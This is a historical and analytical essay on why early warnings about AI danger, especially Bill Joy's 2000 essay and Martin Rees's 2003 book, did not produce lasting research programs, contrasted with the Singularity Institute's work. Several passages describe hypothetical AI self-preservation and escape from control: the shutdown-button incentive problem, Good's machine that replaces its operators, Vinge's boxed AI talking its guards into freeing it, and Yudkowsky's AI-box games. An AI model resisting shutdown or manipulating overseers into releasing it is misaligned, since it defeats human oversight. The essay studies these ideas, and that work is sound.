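# Why early outside warnings about AI produced no lasting research programs

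## What counts as a warning, a research program and a field

AI safety is research on keeping advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm, including through loss of human control. Alignment, one part of AI safety, means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Both stem from an old worry that the makers of a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, might give it the wrong goal or lose the power to stop it.

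In 2026 AI safety has a secure place in AI research. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of where researchers publish work on safety and on race, reports that the venues it covers accepted 34 safety papers in 2020, or 0.5 percent of the total, and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4 percent. Safety papers also overtook papers on AI ethics in 2025. Perhaps 1,100 people worked on AI safety full time that year, about 600 of them on technical problems, but these figures are based on guesses from staff pages and leave out company researchers who spend only part of their time on safety. Britain and the United States have had government AI safety institutes since 2023. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) lists the field's sources of money as the OpenAI Foundation, the technology investors Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, and employees of the leading AI companies.

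Almost none of this existed in 2000. Over the next ten years several well-known people, including Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, and Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, warned that intelligent machines could end human control or human life. Yet the first sustained research on controlling such machines came from the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its main thinker, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was a self-taught twenty-year-old with no university post when he co-founded it.

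Sociologists of science would not have expected that outcome. *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (Frickel and Gross, 2005) sets out the conditions under which an organized attempt to change a discipline tends to succeed. *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser, 2014) summarizes four of them: high-status people with a complaint against prevailing thought, access to money and jobs, places where members meet possible recruits, and a way of presenting the case that appeals to people already in the discipline. Joy and Rees had high status, while the Institute had very little. The theory can partly accommodate this, because neither Joy nor Rees had standing as an AI researcher. Its four propositions are also a starting point drawn from case studies, and Frickel told Muehlhauser that case studies by design do not yield general rules. The same limit applies to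 any comparison of a handful of warnings about AI.

The premise that early outside warnings produced no lasting research programs is also open to question. Joy's and Rees's warnings led to institutions, and machine ethics (research on enabling machines to follow moral principles or make moral decisions) grew into a lasting literature. Whether these cases count as failures depends on what one hoped for, so the terms need to be defined first.

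### Three terms

A *warning* is a public statement that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, whether or not it leads to research. Joy's April 2000 essay in the magazine *Wired* is an example.

A *research program* is work on a stated set of problems that continues for years, with people, money and results that others build on. The Singularity Institute's work on Friendly AI fits this definition. Friendly AI was the Institute's early name for a superintelligence designed to benefit people and to keep that goal as it changes itself. The hardest requirement to meet is that others build on the results, and *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) describes a sequence that meets it. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a machine with almost any goal would tend to protect itself and gather resources, since both help with the goal. The philosopher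 Nick Bostrom developed this into a general thesis about the means that very different machines would share. Nate Soares and colleagues at the Institute then examined a problem that nobody could have posed properly without this earlier work: how much value a machine with a shutdown button should attach to being switched off. If the value is too low, the machine resists. If it is too high, the machine has a reason to provoke its operators into pressing the button. If the designers make the machine exactly indifferent, it has a reason to take large risks and force a shutdown in all but the best outcomes.

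A *field* is several research programs in different institutions that share problems, publish for one another and train newcomers. AI safety had become a field by about 2016, when researchers at OpenAI and at Stuart Russell's new center at the University of California, Berkeley, had begun working on it alongside the Institute and Bostrom's group at Oxford.

These definitions allow for mixed cases. A warning can lead to a research center whose staff work mostly on other dangers, and a research program can succeed on a related problem without addressing loss of control.

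### Warnings before 2000

The idea that machines might take over is older than the computer. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler predicted that machines would come to hold "the real supremacy over the world" and urged people to destroy them all. The passage appears in a chronology in *AI Risk & Opportunity* by lukeprog (2012), the pen name of Luke Muehlhauser. He was running the Singularity Institute when he compiled the chronology, and he later interviewed Frickel.

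Alan Turing, who had laid the foundations of computer science in the 1930s, took up Butler's idea in about 1951. His talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951) was for a BBC radio discussion program made in Manchester. He argued that once machine thinking had started, it would soon outstrip human powers, and "at some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control."

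Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explained how people could lose control of machines in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* (Wiener, 1960). He began with checkers programs that could beat the person who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of training. In his view, they had already escaped their maker's complete control. He also argued that a person can stop a machine only if they learn what it is doing in time, and a fast enough machine will finish before anyone understands what it has begun. The outcome therefore depends on the goal set at the start, and Wiener wrote that people had better be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire." A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles, and a machine that learned strategy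 from war games with badly chosen rules could win on points while sacrificing the nation.

That is recognizably the alignment problem. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe cited the article in 2016, saying that Wiener had stated the problem clearly and that it was still unsolved. But Wiener closed by asking scientists only to use their imagination to examine where new techniques might lead.

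I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, added the idea of runaway growth. Good's paper of 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. The argument that follows is short:

1. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
2. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can, and those machines could do the same in turn.
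3. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

The first such machine would thus be the last invention people need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000. But he also opened the same paper by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early, so he was not simply an alarmist.

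Five years later Good came closer than anyone else of the period to asking for a research program. *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970) called for an association to deal with the dangers. In passages that lukeprog quotes, Good hoped for a thorough discussion of the safeguards by 1980 and explained why an off switch would not be enough. The machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. Good therefore argued that people should consider the machine's "motivation", as they do with politicians. No association followed in that decade, and the paper became briefly famous for its details of Good's secret war work instead. The Singularity Institute eventually described its task in Good's terms, as working out how to make the consequences of the intelligence explosion good rather than bad.

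The most widely read of the early warnings came from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. He listed human extinction among the possible results and argued against each obvious defense. Laws would fail because every advance in automation brings such an advantage that a ban only ensures someone else gets there first. Locking the machine up would fail because a machine that thinks a million times faster than its guards would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that set it free. Built-in rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, which competition would favor.

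Readers convinced by this had little to work on. Vinge suggested projects for a different path, amplifying human intelligence through better networks and interfaces, but none for controlling an AI. He meant the projects to bring the event about in a gentler form.

By 1993, the main ideas had been in print for decades. When a commenter asked lukeprog what use there was in digging through this literature, he admitted that he had found no good ideas in it that were new to him. Later writers had either absorbed the early arguments or arrived at them independently. People had already thought of the danger before 2000, so something else held research back.

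### Five questions for every case

The same five questions apply to each warning from 2000 onward.

1. Was there a problem that a researcher could start on?
2. Did anyone work on it full time?
3. Was there steady money?
4. Was there a place to publish or argue?
5. Were there successors, people who carried the work on after the first person stopped or moved away?

The third and fifth correspond closely to what Frickel and Gross say about resources and recruits, and the fourth overlaps with their point about persuading people already in a discipline. The first has no counterpart among their four propositions, but it matters here because a person can accept a warning and still have nothing to work on.

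Applying these questions to the cases before 2000 rules out the lack of a platform as an explanation. Wiener published in *Science*, Turing spoke on the BBC, and Vinge presented at a NASA symposium. They lacked nearly everything else a research program needs. Good had begun to identify a problem to study, the machine's motivation, but in 1970 nobody had a machine on which to study it. All of these writers had other careers, and none raised money for such research. Vinge quoted Good at length 28 years after Good's paper on ultraintelligent machines, so Good had readers, but no successors had developed the idea in the meantime.

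### Removing the Institute

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if some person, group or event had been absent. The test here is to remove the Singularity Institute from history from 2000 onward, keep everything it did not cause, and ask whether a route remains. A route is a chain of people and events that could have led to an AI safety field without the Institute. If one remains, the next question is how much later the field would have formed.

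Without the Institute, the faster hardware that made deep learning practical around 2012 would still have arrived and the papers by Wiener and Good would still have been written, but Yudkowsky's treatise on Friendly AI would not. Bostrom's work is harder to classify. He was publishing on superintelligence by 1998, two years before the Institute existed, so his interest in the subject didn't depend on it. But *Superintelligence* (2014) also draws on ideas that he and Yudkowsky had developed side by side for more than a decade. Without the Institute, the book might have appeared later or been thinner.

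Removing the Institute is also a smaller change than removing Yudkowsky, who would presumably have gone on writing without it. Some of the Institute's donors and recruits would have pursued the same concern elsewhere, and others would never have come across it.

The word "outside" is similarly hard to define. Here it means outside the network of linked rationalist and effective-altruist communities, with their donors and institutes. Rationalists gathered around Yudkowsky's writings on clear thinking, while effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of time or money. Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, was well outside this network when he discussed the risk from AI at some length in a 2004 book. MIRI's blog later described his analysis as apparently independent of Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and noted that he had a different fear, that machines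 would become self-aware and refuse to take orders from less intelligent humans.

Most cases are harder to classify. Bostrom held an Oxford post, but he and Yudkowsky had both developed ideas on the extropians mailing list, a forum for technological optimists that opened in 1991. Rees wrote his 2003 book without the network's help, but Tallinn, who co-founded the Cambridge center with him in 2012, also gave money to the Institute. Independence is therefore a matter of degree. It can change over time, and someone paid by an institution may have developed their ideas outside it.

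### A timeline, 2000 to 2016

Most of the dates below follow the *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology that is useful but visibly skewed in what it includes. It has three separate entries for role-playing games in which Yudkowsky, playing an imprisoned AI, talked a human gatekeeper into letting it out, but none for Rees's book or for the book by Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher who predicted a war over whether to build godlike machines. The table includes both books.

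| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2000 | *Wired* publishes Joy's essay in April. Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins found the Singularity Institute on July 27. |
| 2001 | Yudkowsky publishes *Creating Friendly AI*. |
| 2003 | Rees publishes *Our Final Century*. Bostrom describes a machine that pursues the making of paperclips at any cost. |
| 2005 | De Garis publishes *The Artilect War*. Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. A symposium in the United States marks out machine ethics as a field. |
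| 2006 | Yudkowsky begins writing on the blog *Overcoming Bias*; the posts later seed the forum LessWrong. |
| 2008 | Omohundro publishes "The Basic AI Drives". Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen publish *Moral Machines*, on building machines that make moral decisions. |
| 2010 | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman found the AI company DeepMind in London. |
| 2012 | Deep learning, which trains neural networks of many layers, begins its rapid rise. Rees, Tallinn and the philosopher Huw Price found the Cambridge center, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. |
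| 2013 | The Singularity Institute becomes MIRI. |
| 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology, opens. |
| 2015 | AI researchers and safety advocates meet in Puerto Rico, and an open letter on AI follows. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others found OpenAI. |
| 2016 | Researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities publish "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Russell's center opens at Berkeley. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy makes AI safety a focus. |

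## Bill Joy's call to give up dangerous research, 2000

Few people in the computer industry had more standing than Bill Joy when he published his warning. As a graduate student at Berkeley in the 1970s, he put together the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. He co-founded Sun Microsystems, where he designed microprocessors and worked on the Java programming language. In October 1999 the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, an honorary society of scholars, admitted him. In a short speech at the ceremony, he warned that powerful new technologies would soon be within reach of small groups. The Academy later printed the speech as *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (Joy, 2000). By then *Wired* had run a much longer version, *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), as a cover story.

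### The argument of the essay

Joy dated his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar during a technology conference. Kurzweil was telling the philosopher John Searle that people would become robots or merge with them, and Searle was objecting that robots could not be conscious. Joy had always considered such talk science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil's record. Kurzweil gave him part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

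One passage in Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* troubled Joy more than the rest. It assumes that machines can do everything better than people, and describes two cases. In the first, people let the machines make more and more decisions because the machines decide better. Eventually society becomes too complex for people to run, and switching the machines off would amount to suicide. In the second, a small elite keeps control of the machines and no longer needs everyone else. Readers learned only on turning the page that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy thought Kaczynski was criminally insane but saw some merit in his reasoning.

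Joy found similar material in *Robot*, a book by Hans Moravec, a leading roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec compared people to the marsupials of South America, which northern mammals almost wiped out within a few thousand years after a land bridge joined the continents. He argued that in a completely free market, robot industries would compete for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. Taxes and laws might postpone this for a long time, but Moravec expected robots to eventually succeed humanity. Joy flew to Los Angeles to ask the computer designer Danny Hillis about these passages, and Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them.

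Joy's own contribution was to connect robots with genetic engineering and nanotechnology, the building of machines from individual atoms and molecules. Until 1999 he had thought progress in computer chips might stall around 2010. News of molecular electronics, which uses single molecules as circuit elements, convinced him that by 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, enough for an intelligent robot. From there he thought it "only a small step" to a robot species that makes evolved copies of itself. All three technologies carried the same danger, because an organism or machine that copies itself, unlike a bomb that explodes once, can spread beyond anyone's control.

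Joy thought self-replication was more dangerous because a lone individual could start it. Nuclear weapons had needed rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons had tended to need large facilities, so only states had been able to build them. He believed the new technologies would need little except knowledge, which anyone can duplicate.

Joy next considered defenses and rejected them. Eric Drexler, whose book *Engines of Creation* had made nanotechnology famous, had proposed a shield of tiny machines to act as an immune system for the biosphere. Joy answered that such a shield could attack the biosphere, as an immune system sometimes attacks its own body. He briefly extended the argument to robots and engineered organisms, saying that nobody could build shields against them in time and that the side effects of trying would be at least as dangerous as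 the original threat.

Joy concluded that the only option left was relinquishment, which meant no longer pursuing certain dangerous kinds of knowledge and technology. His model was the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons, followed by the international conventions of 1972 and 1993 against biological and chemical weapons. He admitted that compliance would be harder to check because companies, rather than weapons laboratories, were doing the work, and the same experiment could serve a harmless product or a forbidden one. Inspectors would therefore need unprecedented access to commercial sites and computer networks, which would compromise privacy and trade secrets. Scientists and engineers would have to adopt a code of conduct resembling the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it, even if doing so required great personal sacrifice.

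The precedent was weaker than Joy suggested. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons program after signing.

### Nothing for an AI researcher to work on

Joy asked researchers to stop and gave them no technical problem in AI to work on. An AI researcher who fully agreed with him in 2000 could have resigned, reported a colleague or joined a discussion.

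One reason is the dangers Joy chose. Kaczynski described people drifting into dependence on machines, and Moravec described people losing an economic competition. Neither account depends much on what goal the designers give the machine, the question that Wiener had put at the center in 1960. Kaczynski even said it was impossible to guess how machines that made all their own decisions would behave, which would make research on their behavior pointless. Joy came closest to the subject in a footnote listing Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. When he dismissed shields, he considered only defenses against a dangerous robot and did not consider designing a safe one.

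Joy was well placed to see that possibility because he had spent more than twenty years trying to make computers reliable. He took his limited success as evidence that people overestimate their ability to design things. Someone else might have concluded that the reliability of intelligent machines needed study. Joy moved slightly in this direction in a May 2000 talk at the National Science Foundation. Jackson (2000) reported in *Sun's Bill Joy doubts good things will come in small packages* that Joy said he would not work on nanotechnology and preferred highly reliable systems, which he saw as protective technology, but he had ordinary software in mind. President Clinton had meanwhile proposed spending $274 million on nanotechnology in the coming fiscal year, so Joy was urging that field to turn down new money without offering it an alternative program.

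Later that year Joy complained that people had misread him. According to a conference report relayed by the Foresight Institute, Drexler's nanotechnology organization, he said he was calling for a return to common sense, not for a ban on types of research. This is hard to reconcile with his essay, whose one firm recommendation was to limit the pursuit of some knowledge and to send in inspectors.

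### How people received it

The *Washington Post* and the *New York Times* both reported on the essay in mid-March, before it reached newsstands. Joy told the *Post* that he meant it to recall Albert Einstein's 1939 letter warning President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb. When the *Post*'s reporter asked how he personally would stop the danger, Joy said "I'm trailing off here" partway through a sentence about Sun as an ethical innovator.

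Joy's warning did not move his own industry. He conceded to Chaudhry (2000), in *Valley to Bill Joy*, that there had been no broad outpouring of concern and that ordinary people seemed to get the point more easily. Moravec told Chaudhry that humans turning into robots was inevitable and desirable. Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher, said that giving up the research was impossible, and also foolish because other countries might develop the technology anyway. John Koza, who worked on programs that evolve, said scientists had discussed all these issues in the early 1990s.

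Most of the published replies made some version of Merkle's objection. Kurzweil, who had started Joy worrying, argued in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that the developments were inevitable and recommended ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, Max More dismissed worldwide relinquishment as obviously unrealistic. More was a founder of the Extropy Institute, which promoted using technology to improve the human condition. *Not By Reason Alone* (MIT Technology Review, 2000) rejected a halt on different grounds, doubting that anyone could foresee the effects of research well enough to know what to stop. Selmer Bringsjord, an AI researcher, later answered Joy from the perspective of machine ethics.

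In February 2001, Joy shared a panel at Grace Cathedral in San Francisco with Manuela Veloso, who built robots at Carnegie Mellon, before an audience of about 200. Veloso pointed out that her robots depended on fast computers of the kind Joy made, and offered him a bargain that Scheinin (2001) recorded in *Guiding Science*: "You shut Sun and I will close my laboratory." Neither of them did so. The exchange shows how little a researcher gains by being the first to stop voluntarily, since they give up a career while the work continues elsewhere.

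### Brown and Duguid's reply

The most substantial criticism came from John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox and head of its Palo Alto research center, and Paul Duguid, a social researcher at Berkeley. They published a short version within weeks, *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (Brown and Duguid, 2000), and a longer one the next year, *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001). They agreed with Joy that the technologies deserved serious thought, but objected that he looked at technology in isolation, as if nothing else would happen while it advanced.

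They argued that technology and society develop together. Inventions change how people live, but governments, courts, markets and protest movements also change which inventions spread and in what form. Nuclear power was their main example. Forecasters in the 1940s and 1950s expected a small reactor in every home, and as late as 1974 experts predicted that the United States would have some 4,000 nuclear plants by the end of the century, but it had about 100. Accidents, regulators, environmental campaigns and treaties had sharply slowed the technology's growth. Genetically modified food was meeting similar resistance as Joy wrote. In about a year, protests and boycotts had put supporters of a business that had looked unstoppable on the defensive. Licenses for StarLink, an engineered corn, earned its maker less than $1 million, while dealing with food contaminated by it was costing the company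 hundreds of millions.

Brown and Duguid also accused futurists of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", meaning that they treat every step after the first as trivial. They thought Joy did this when he went from molecules that copy themselves to a robot species. They also argued that warnings can help society prevent the disasters they predict, as those of Thomas Malthus and H. G. Wells had. They placed Joy in this tradition, as someone who knew how to sound an alarm but had thought little about how to respond to it. He proposed that individual scientists refuse to do dangerous work, which they considered a weak remedy for the threat he described.

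This criticism of Joy's forecasting holds up well for nanotechnology, which has produced nothing like a self-copying plague, but less well for AI. Brown and Duguid called worries about robots premature because robots could not learn in any significant way, and without learning they would lack common sense for a long time. Deep learning undermined that argument a little over a decade later.

In Brown and Duguid's examples of society restraining a technology, people resisted nuclear reactors and genetically modified crops after they had seen the products or the accidents, and the early harm was limited enough to learn from. Joy had already argued that self-copying technology might not allow this, because people who do the right thing only after trying everything else may be too late. Brown and Duguid did not show that he was wrong about that, and they gave researchers no more to do than he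 had. If society adapts as it goes along, a specialized research program on controlling intelligent machines has no obvious place.

### The circle around the Singularity Institute

A member of SL4, the mailing list associated with the Singularity Institute, forwarded the *Washington Post* story about the essay on March 12, 2000, more than four months before the Institute existed. Three weeks later, Greg A (2000), the chief executive of a small software company, answered that the solution was more automation, of the kind his company was developing, with enough restraint to preserve people's essential humanity.

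Reactions on the extropians list, an older forum where Yudkowsky and Bostrom had both developed ideas, were often hostile. In a thread titled *Re: The Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), M. E. Smith predicted that many members would disagree with Joy because he thought the end of humanity "can and should be prevented." Fehlinger (2000), in *Bill Joy: enemy of the Singularity?*, found the comparison with Einstein sanctimonious. A year later, in *Relinquish JXTA*, a member signing as Hal called Joy a hypocrite for continuing to build new software at Sun and proposed using that software for the technologies Joy feared.

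Unlike these critics, Yudkowsky accepted the danger. In a February 2001 message, *Re: Bill Joy again*, he wrote that all of Joy's threats were "more or less real" and that only the remedies were unworkable (Yudkowsky, 2001). He explained why in April, when Eugene Leitl, another member of the list, sided with Joy and asked people only to hold off until they were ready.

Yudkowsky's answer, *Re: Keeping AI at bay* (Yudkowsky, 2001), compares two hypothetical policies. The first has a 1 percent chance of eliminating the risk of human extinction and a 99 percent chance of leaving a 60 percent risk, for a total risk of 59.4 percent. The second leaves a 20 percent risk for certain, about a third as much. Someone who finds any risk of extinction intolerable will still prefer the first policy, because only it offers any chance of complete safety. Yudkowsky believed that Joy was making this mistake.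 He argued that a ban would probably fail and that rogue factions would then develop AI or nanotechnology in secret, which would be worse than open development.

The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on the 1 percent, an illustrative number that the message contains no evidence for. If the other figures stay the same, relinquishment becomes the safer policy once its chance of success exceeds two-thirds. So the disagreement was over whether a ban could work. Leitl was also asking for a delay rather than a permanent ban. Yudkowsky replied that slowing down would increase the risk, and that Leitl would have to argue the opposite in as much detail as Yudkowsky had argued his own side.

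Yudkowsky also argued that it was better to develop Friendly AI before nanotechnology, because success with Friendly AI would help more with nanotechnology than the reverse. He and Joy started from much the same fear. But Yudkowsky did not believe that anyone could stop the technology, so he had to ask how to make it safe, and he and the Institute could start on that question at once.

### Joy's search for a remedy

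Joy had begun looking for allies before the essay appeared. He had twice raised the issues at events of the Aspen Institute, a policy forum. He had also proposed that the American Academy take them up as an extension of its work with the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists had discussed nuclear arms control since 1957, a start that Joy said came roughly 15 years too late. The Academy proposal was the most likely to produce something permanent, since Pugwash already had members, meetings and standing with governments, but it is unclear whether the Academy ever acted on it.

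Soon after the essay, Joy published a short list of suggestions in the *Washington Post*, and he later wished it had received more attention. At Grace Cathedral in 2001 he offered three ideas: the scientists' oath, making companies account for the risk of catastrophe in their finances, and limits on free speech to keep dangerous technical knowledge from spreading. Nobody on the panel took up the last one. All his new evidence came from biology. Russian scientists had made anthrax that resisted vaccines, and Australian scientists trying to develop a contraceptive vaccine for mice had accidentally created a disease that killed the mice.

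Meanwhile, Joy was writing a book. He had signed a contract and moved into a New York hotel, where one room was full of books on plague and nuclear explosions. He was in the city on September 11, 2001. Thousands of people then began writing about small groups causing mass destruction.

In *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, a *Wired* interview, Reiss (2003) asked Joy, who had just left Sun, what had become of the project. Joy said there were two manuscripts. The first was a wake-up call, which he said nobody needed any longer. The second contained prescriptions, and he was holding it back because he was not satisfied with them: "You don't get two shots at something like this." When Reiss pointed out that the essay had not dealt with what needed to be done, Joy answered that it would have been less striking if he had proposed solutions.

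He was probably right about the publicity. But the gap seems to have been more than a choice of style, since after three years and two manuscripts he still had no remedy he was prepared to publish as a book. In the essay he had wanted governments to enforce restraint, but he told Reiss that scientific communities should police themselves instead, with international organizations promoting ethical conduct. Asked what would persuade scientists to accept this, he answered "catastrophe."

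### The pandemic fund of 2006

Around 2005 Joy joined Kleiner Perkins, the Silicon Valley venture capital firm that had backed Sun, Amazon and Google. In February 2006 the firm announced a $200 million Pandemic and Bio Defense Fund, to be spent on surveillance, diagnostics, vaccines and drugs over three years. VentureBeat (2006) called it the nation's first fund of its kind and said it was no surprise that Kleiner moved first, given that Joy was a partner. The firm could have put the money into its new $600 million general fund, which had almost the same investors. Dana Mead, a partner, explained in BioCentury's *Ebb & Flow* (2006) that the firm kept the two separate as "a call to action" to government and other investors.

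Some of the investments proved useful. Axios' *The legacy of Kleiner Perkins' 2006 pandemic fund* (2020) described where several of them stood in the early months of COVID-19. BioCryst, the first company in the fund, had received emergency approval in the United States for an antiviral during the 2009 swine flu outbreak, and in April 2020 it began testing another on COVID-19 patients. Novavax was about to begin trials of a vaccine candidate. A new owner was increasing production of a portable ventilator that Breathe Technologies had designed. The founders of a fourth company, Juvaris, had since started SutroVax, which was developing a pneumonia vaccine.

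The fund's partners also helped create the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), the American agency that develops and buys drugs for public health emergencies. BARDA was founded in 2006, and in 2020 it awarded the biotechnology company Moderna $483 million for its COVID-19 vaccine. Beth Seidenberg, a physician and Kleiner partner, told Axios that she had been in Washington once or twice a month talking to congressional staff about creating such an agency, modeled on the Defense Department's research arm. Her account shows that the partners helped but not how much, since many other people also had an interest in the agency.

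Kleiner Perkins never raised a second pandemic fund, mainly because it had decided to stop raising small specialized funds of any kind, according to Axios. The firm later lost all its partners who focused on health care. BARDA was by then an established part of the government and continued its work.

Joy's own account gives some support to the idea that his warning led to action, though on pathogens rather than AI. At the TED conference in February 2006, in *What I'm worried about, what I'm excited about*, he said that he and Kurzweil had written a *New York Times* article a few months earlier on the danger of publishing the genome of the 1918 flu virus. The partners John Doerr and Brook Byers then "got concerned", and the firm began looking for gaps in the world's preparations for a pandemic and found ten. The article was itself a small act of relinquishment, and Kurzweil supported it although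 he had publicly rejected the general idea. Institutional Investor's *Pandemic fund a natural for Kleiner* also repeated a newspaper report that Doerr and Joy had been warning about pandemics for years.

Other evidence suggests that Joy's role was smaller. When Kleiner Perkins announced the fund, it quoted Byers, Doerr and Seidenberg but not Joy, whose name appeared only in a list of partners in the general fund. Axios did not mention him. Avian flu was already alarming the public in 2006, and the firm had invested in biotechnology since 1977, so it might well have raised such a fund without him. Most likely, Joy helped start the discussion and colleagues with medical expertise did most of the remaining work.

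The fund was also the opposite of what Joy had recommended in his essay. Vaccines and diagnostics are shields, and he had written in 2000 that shields against genetic engineering would come too late and do as much harm as the threat. By 2006 he accepted the need for "sensible defense", because no limit on access would stop every madman. But he told the TED audience that the fund did not solve the larger problem he had raised in *Wired*, since more technology could not fix a failure to manage technology. He called instead for limits on access to dangerous information and for making companies insure themselves against catastrophe.

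He did not mention robots or artificial intelligence in that talk. His firm could list the products needed against pandemics that did not yet exist, the companies that could make them and the governments that would buy them, but nobody in 2006 could have drawn up a similar list for controlling intelligent machines. Joy does not appear to have been prominent in the public argument over AI since 2023, when the subject of his essay's title returned to the news.

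## Martin Rees's book of 2003 and the Cambridge centre of 2012

Three years after Joy's essay, Martin Rees published a book that warned of more dangers and had more scientific standing behind it. Rees, a Cambridge cosmologist and Astronomer Royal, told Vision (*Our Fragile Future*) that the book grew out of years of talks to students on arms control, the environment and the responsibilities of scientists. He called it *Our Final Century?*, but he recalled in a lecture (Rees 2014, *Martin Rees: The world in 2050 and beyond*) that his British publisher deleted the question mark. His American publisher changed the title to *Our Final Hour*.

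### The argument of the book

Like Joy, Rees feared that new technology would let individuals cause catastrophes, and he imagined a doomsday machine with "millions of independent fingers" on its button. With so many people able to cause a disaster, one can be likely even if madmen are rare. If a million people each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one that year would be 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 63 percent. These figures are invented, but they show why Rees worried about careless people as well as malicious ones, since mistakes add to the total risk just as attacks do.

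Turney (2003), in *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, a review for the *Independent*, reported that "bio-error or bio-terror" alarmed Rees most, because engineered viruses were closer to reality than the other new dangers he described. Those included self-copying nanomachines and physics experiments that might conceivably destroy the planet. Rees reasoned about such remote possibilities as Pascal had about God, multiplying a very small probability by the number of people who would die to get a result that may still be large enough to matter.

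The physicist Robert Park, who reviewed the book in "End of the world?" for *Issues in Science and Technology*, thought the danger from self-copying nanomachines was zero. He pointed out that bacteria already turn their surroundings into copies of themselves, and they stop when the local food runs out. Park also objected that too much caution has victims too. The AIDS epidemic, he argued, would have been far worse if HIV had appeared ten years earlier, before biologists had the tools to identify the infection.

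Rees had less to offer on remedies. Turney had hoped for serious thoughts about solutions and found two: a narrower gap between rich and poor and more tolerance of surveillance. Rees also wanted the public to have a say in experiments with a tiny risk of utter disaster. He did not share Joy's hope that inspectors could hold back dangerous research. He told Vision that the same discovery has good and bad uses, and that rules against the bad ones would be very hard to enforce worldwide. He hoped that greater awareness would lead people to favor safer technologies. Researchers in biology, physics and AI could all have agreed with the book without changing their work.

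### What the fifty percent refers to

In the book's most famous claim, Rees gives no better than even odds that "our present civilisation on Earth will survive to the end of the present century." The claim is about civilization, not the human species. Rees told Vision that he meant a 50 percent chance of a setback as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war, and that he thought it unlikely that everyone would die. This is somewhat milder than the sentence in the book, since a civilization might survive a terrible setback. He repeated in 2014 that he had not expected people to wipe themselves out.

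Several reviewers, including the former diplomat Crispin Tickell in *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, reported the claim correctly. Tickell doubted the odds because he had more faith in human ingenuity. But the edition he reviewed was subtitled "The 50-50 Threat to Humanity's Survival", so the confusion began on the cover. The bookseller's description in QBD Books' *Will the Human Race Survive the Twenty-First Century?* gives "our species" a 50/50 chance. More than twenty years later, Yetman (2026), in *A Scientist From The Early 2000s Predicted Humanity's Odds Of Surviving*, quoted the sentence accurately under a headline that again referred to humanity's odds.

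Turney called the figure "pretty much guesswork", which seems fair for dangers that had never occurred. Readers can learn very little about AI from it, because it was based mostly on biological dangers.

### Intelligent machines in the book

In his prologue, Rees lists superintelligent computers last among the new threats, after engineered viruses, character-changing drugs and nanomachines, and no chapter title mentions machines. He repeated Good's line about the last invention, but he placed Vinge and Kurzweil "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe" and compared belief in a coming singularity to belief in the Rapture, when some Christians expect to be taken up to heaven. Burden considers this skepticism reasonable because the claims about superintelligence then had no formal theory or observations to support them.

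Readers of Rees's book could easily miss the subject of AI. In *Apocalypse Now*, the philosopher A. C. Grayling summed up the threats in the book as nuclear, biological and environmental.

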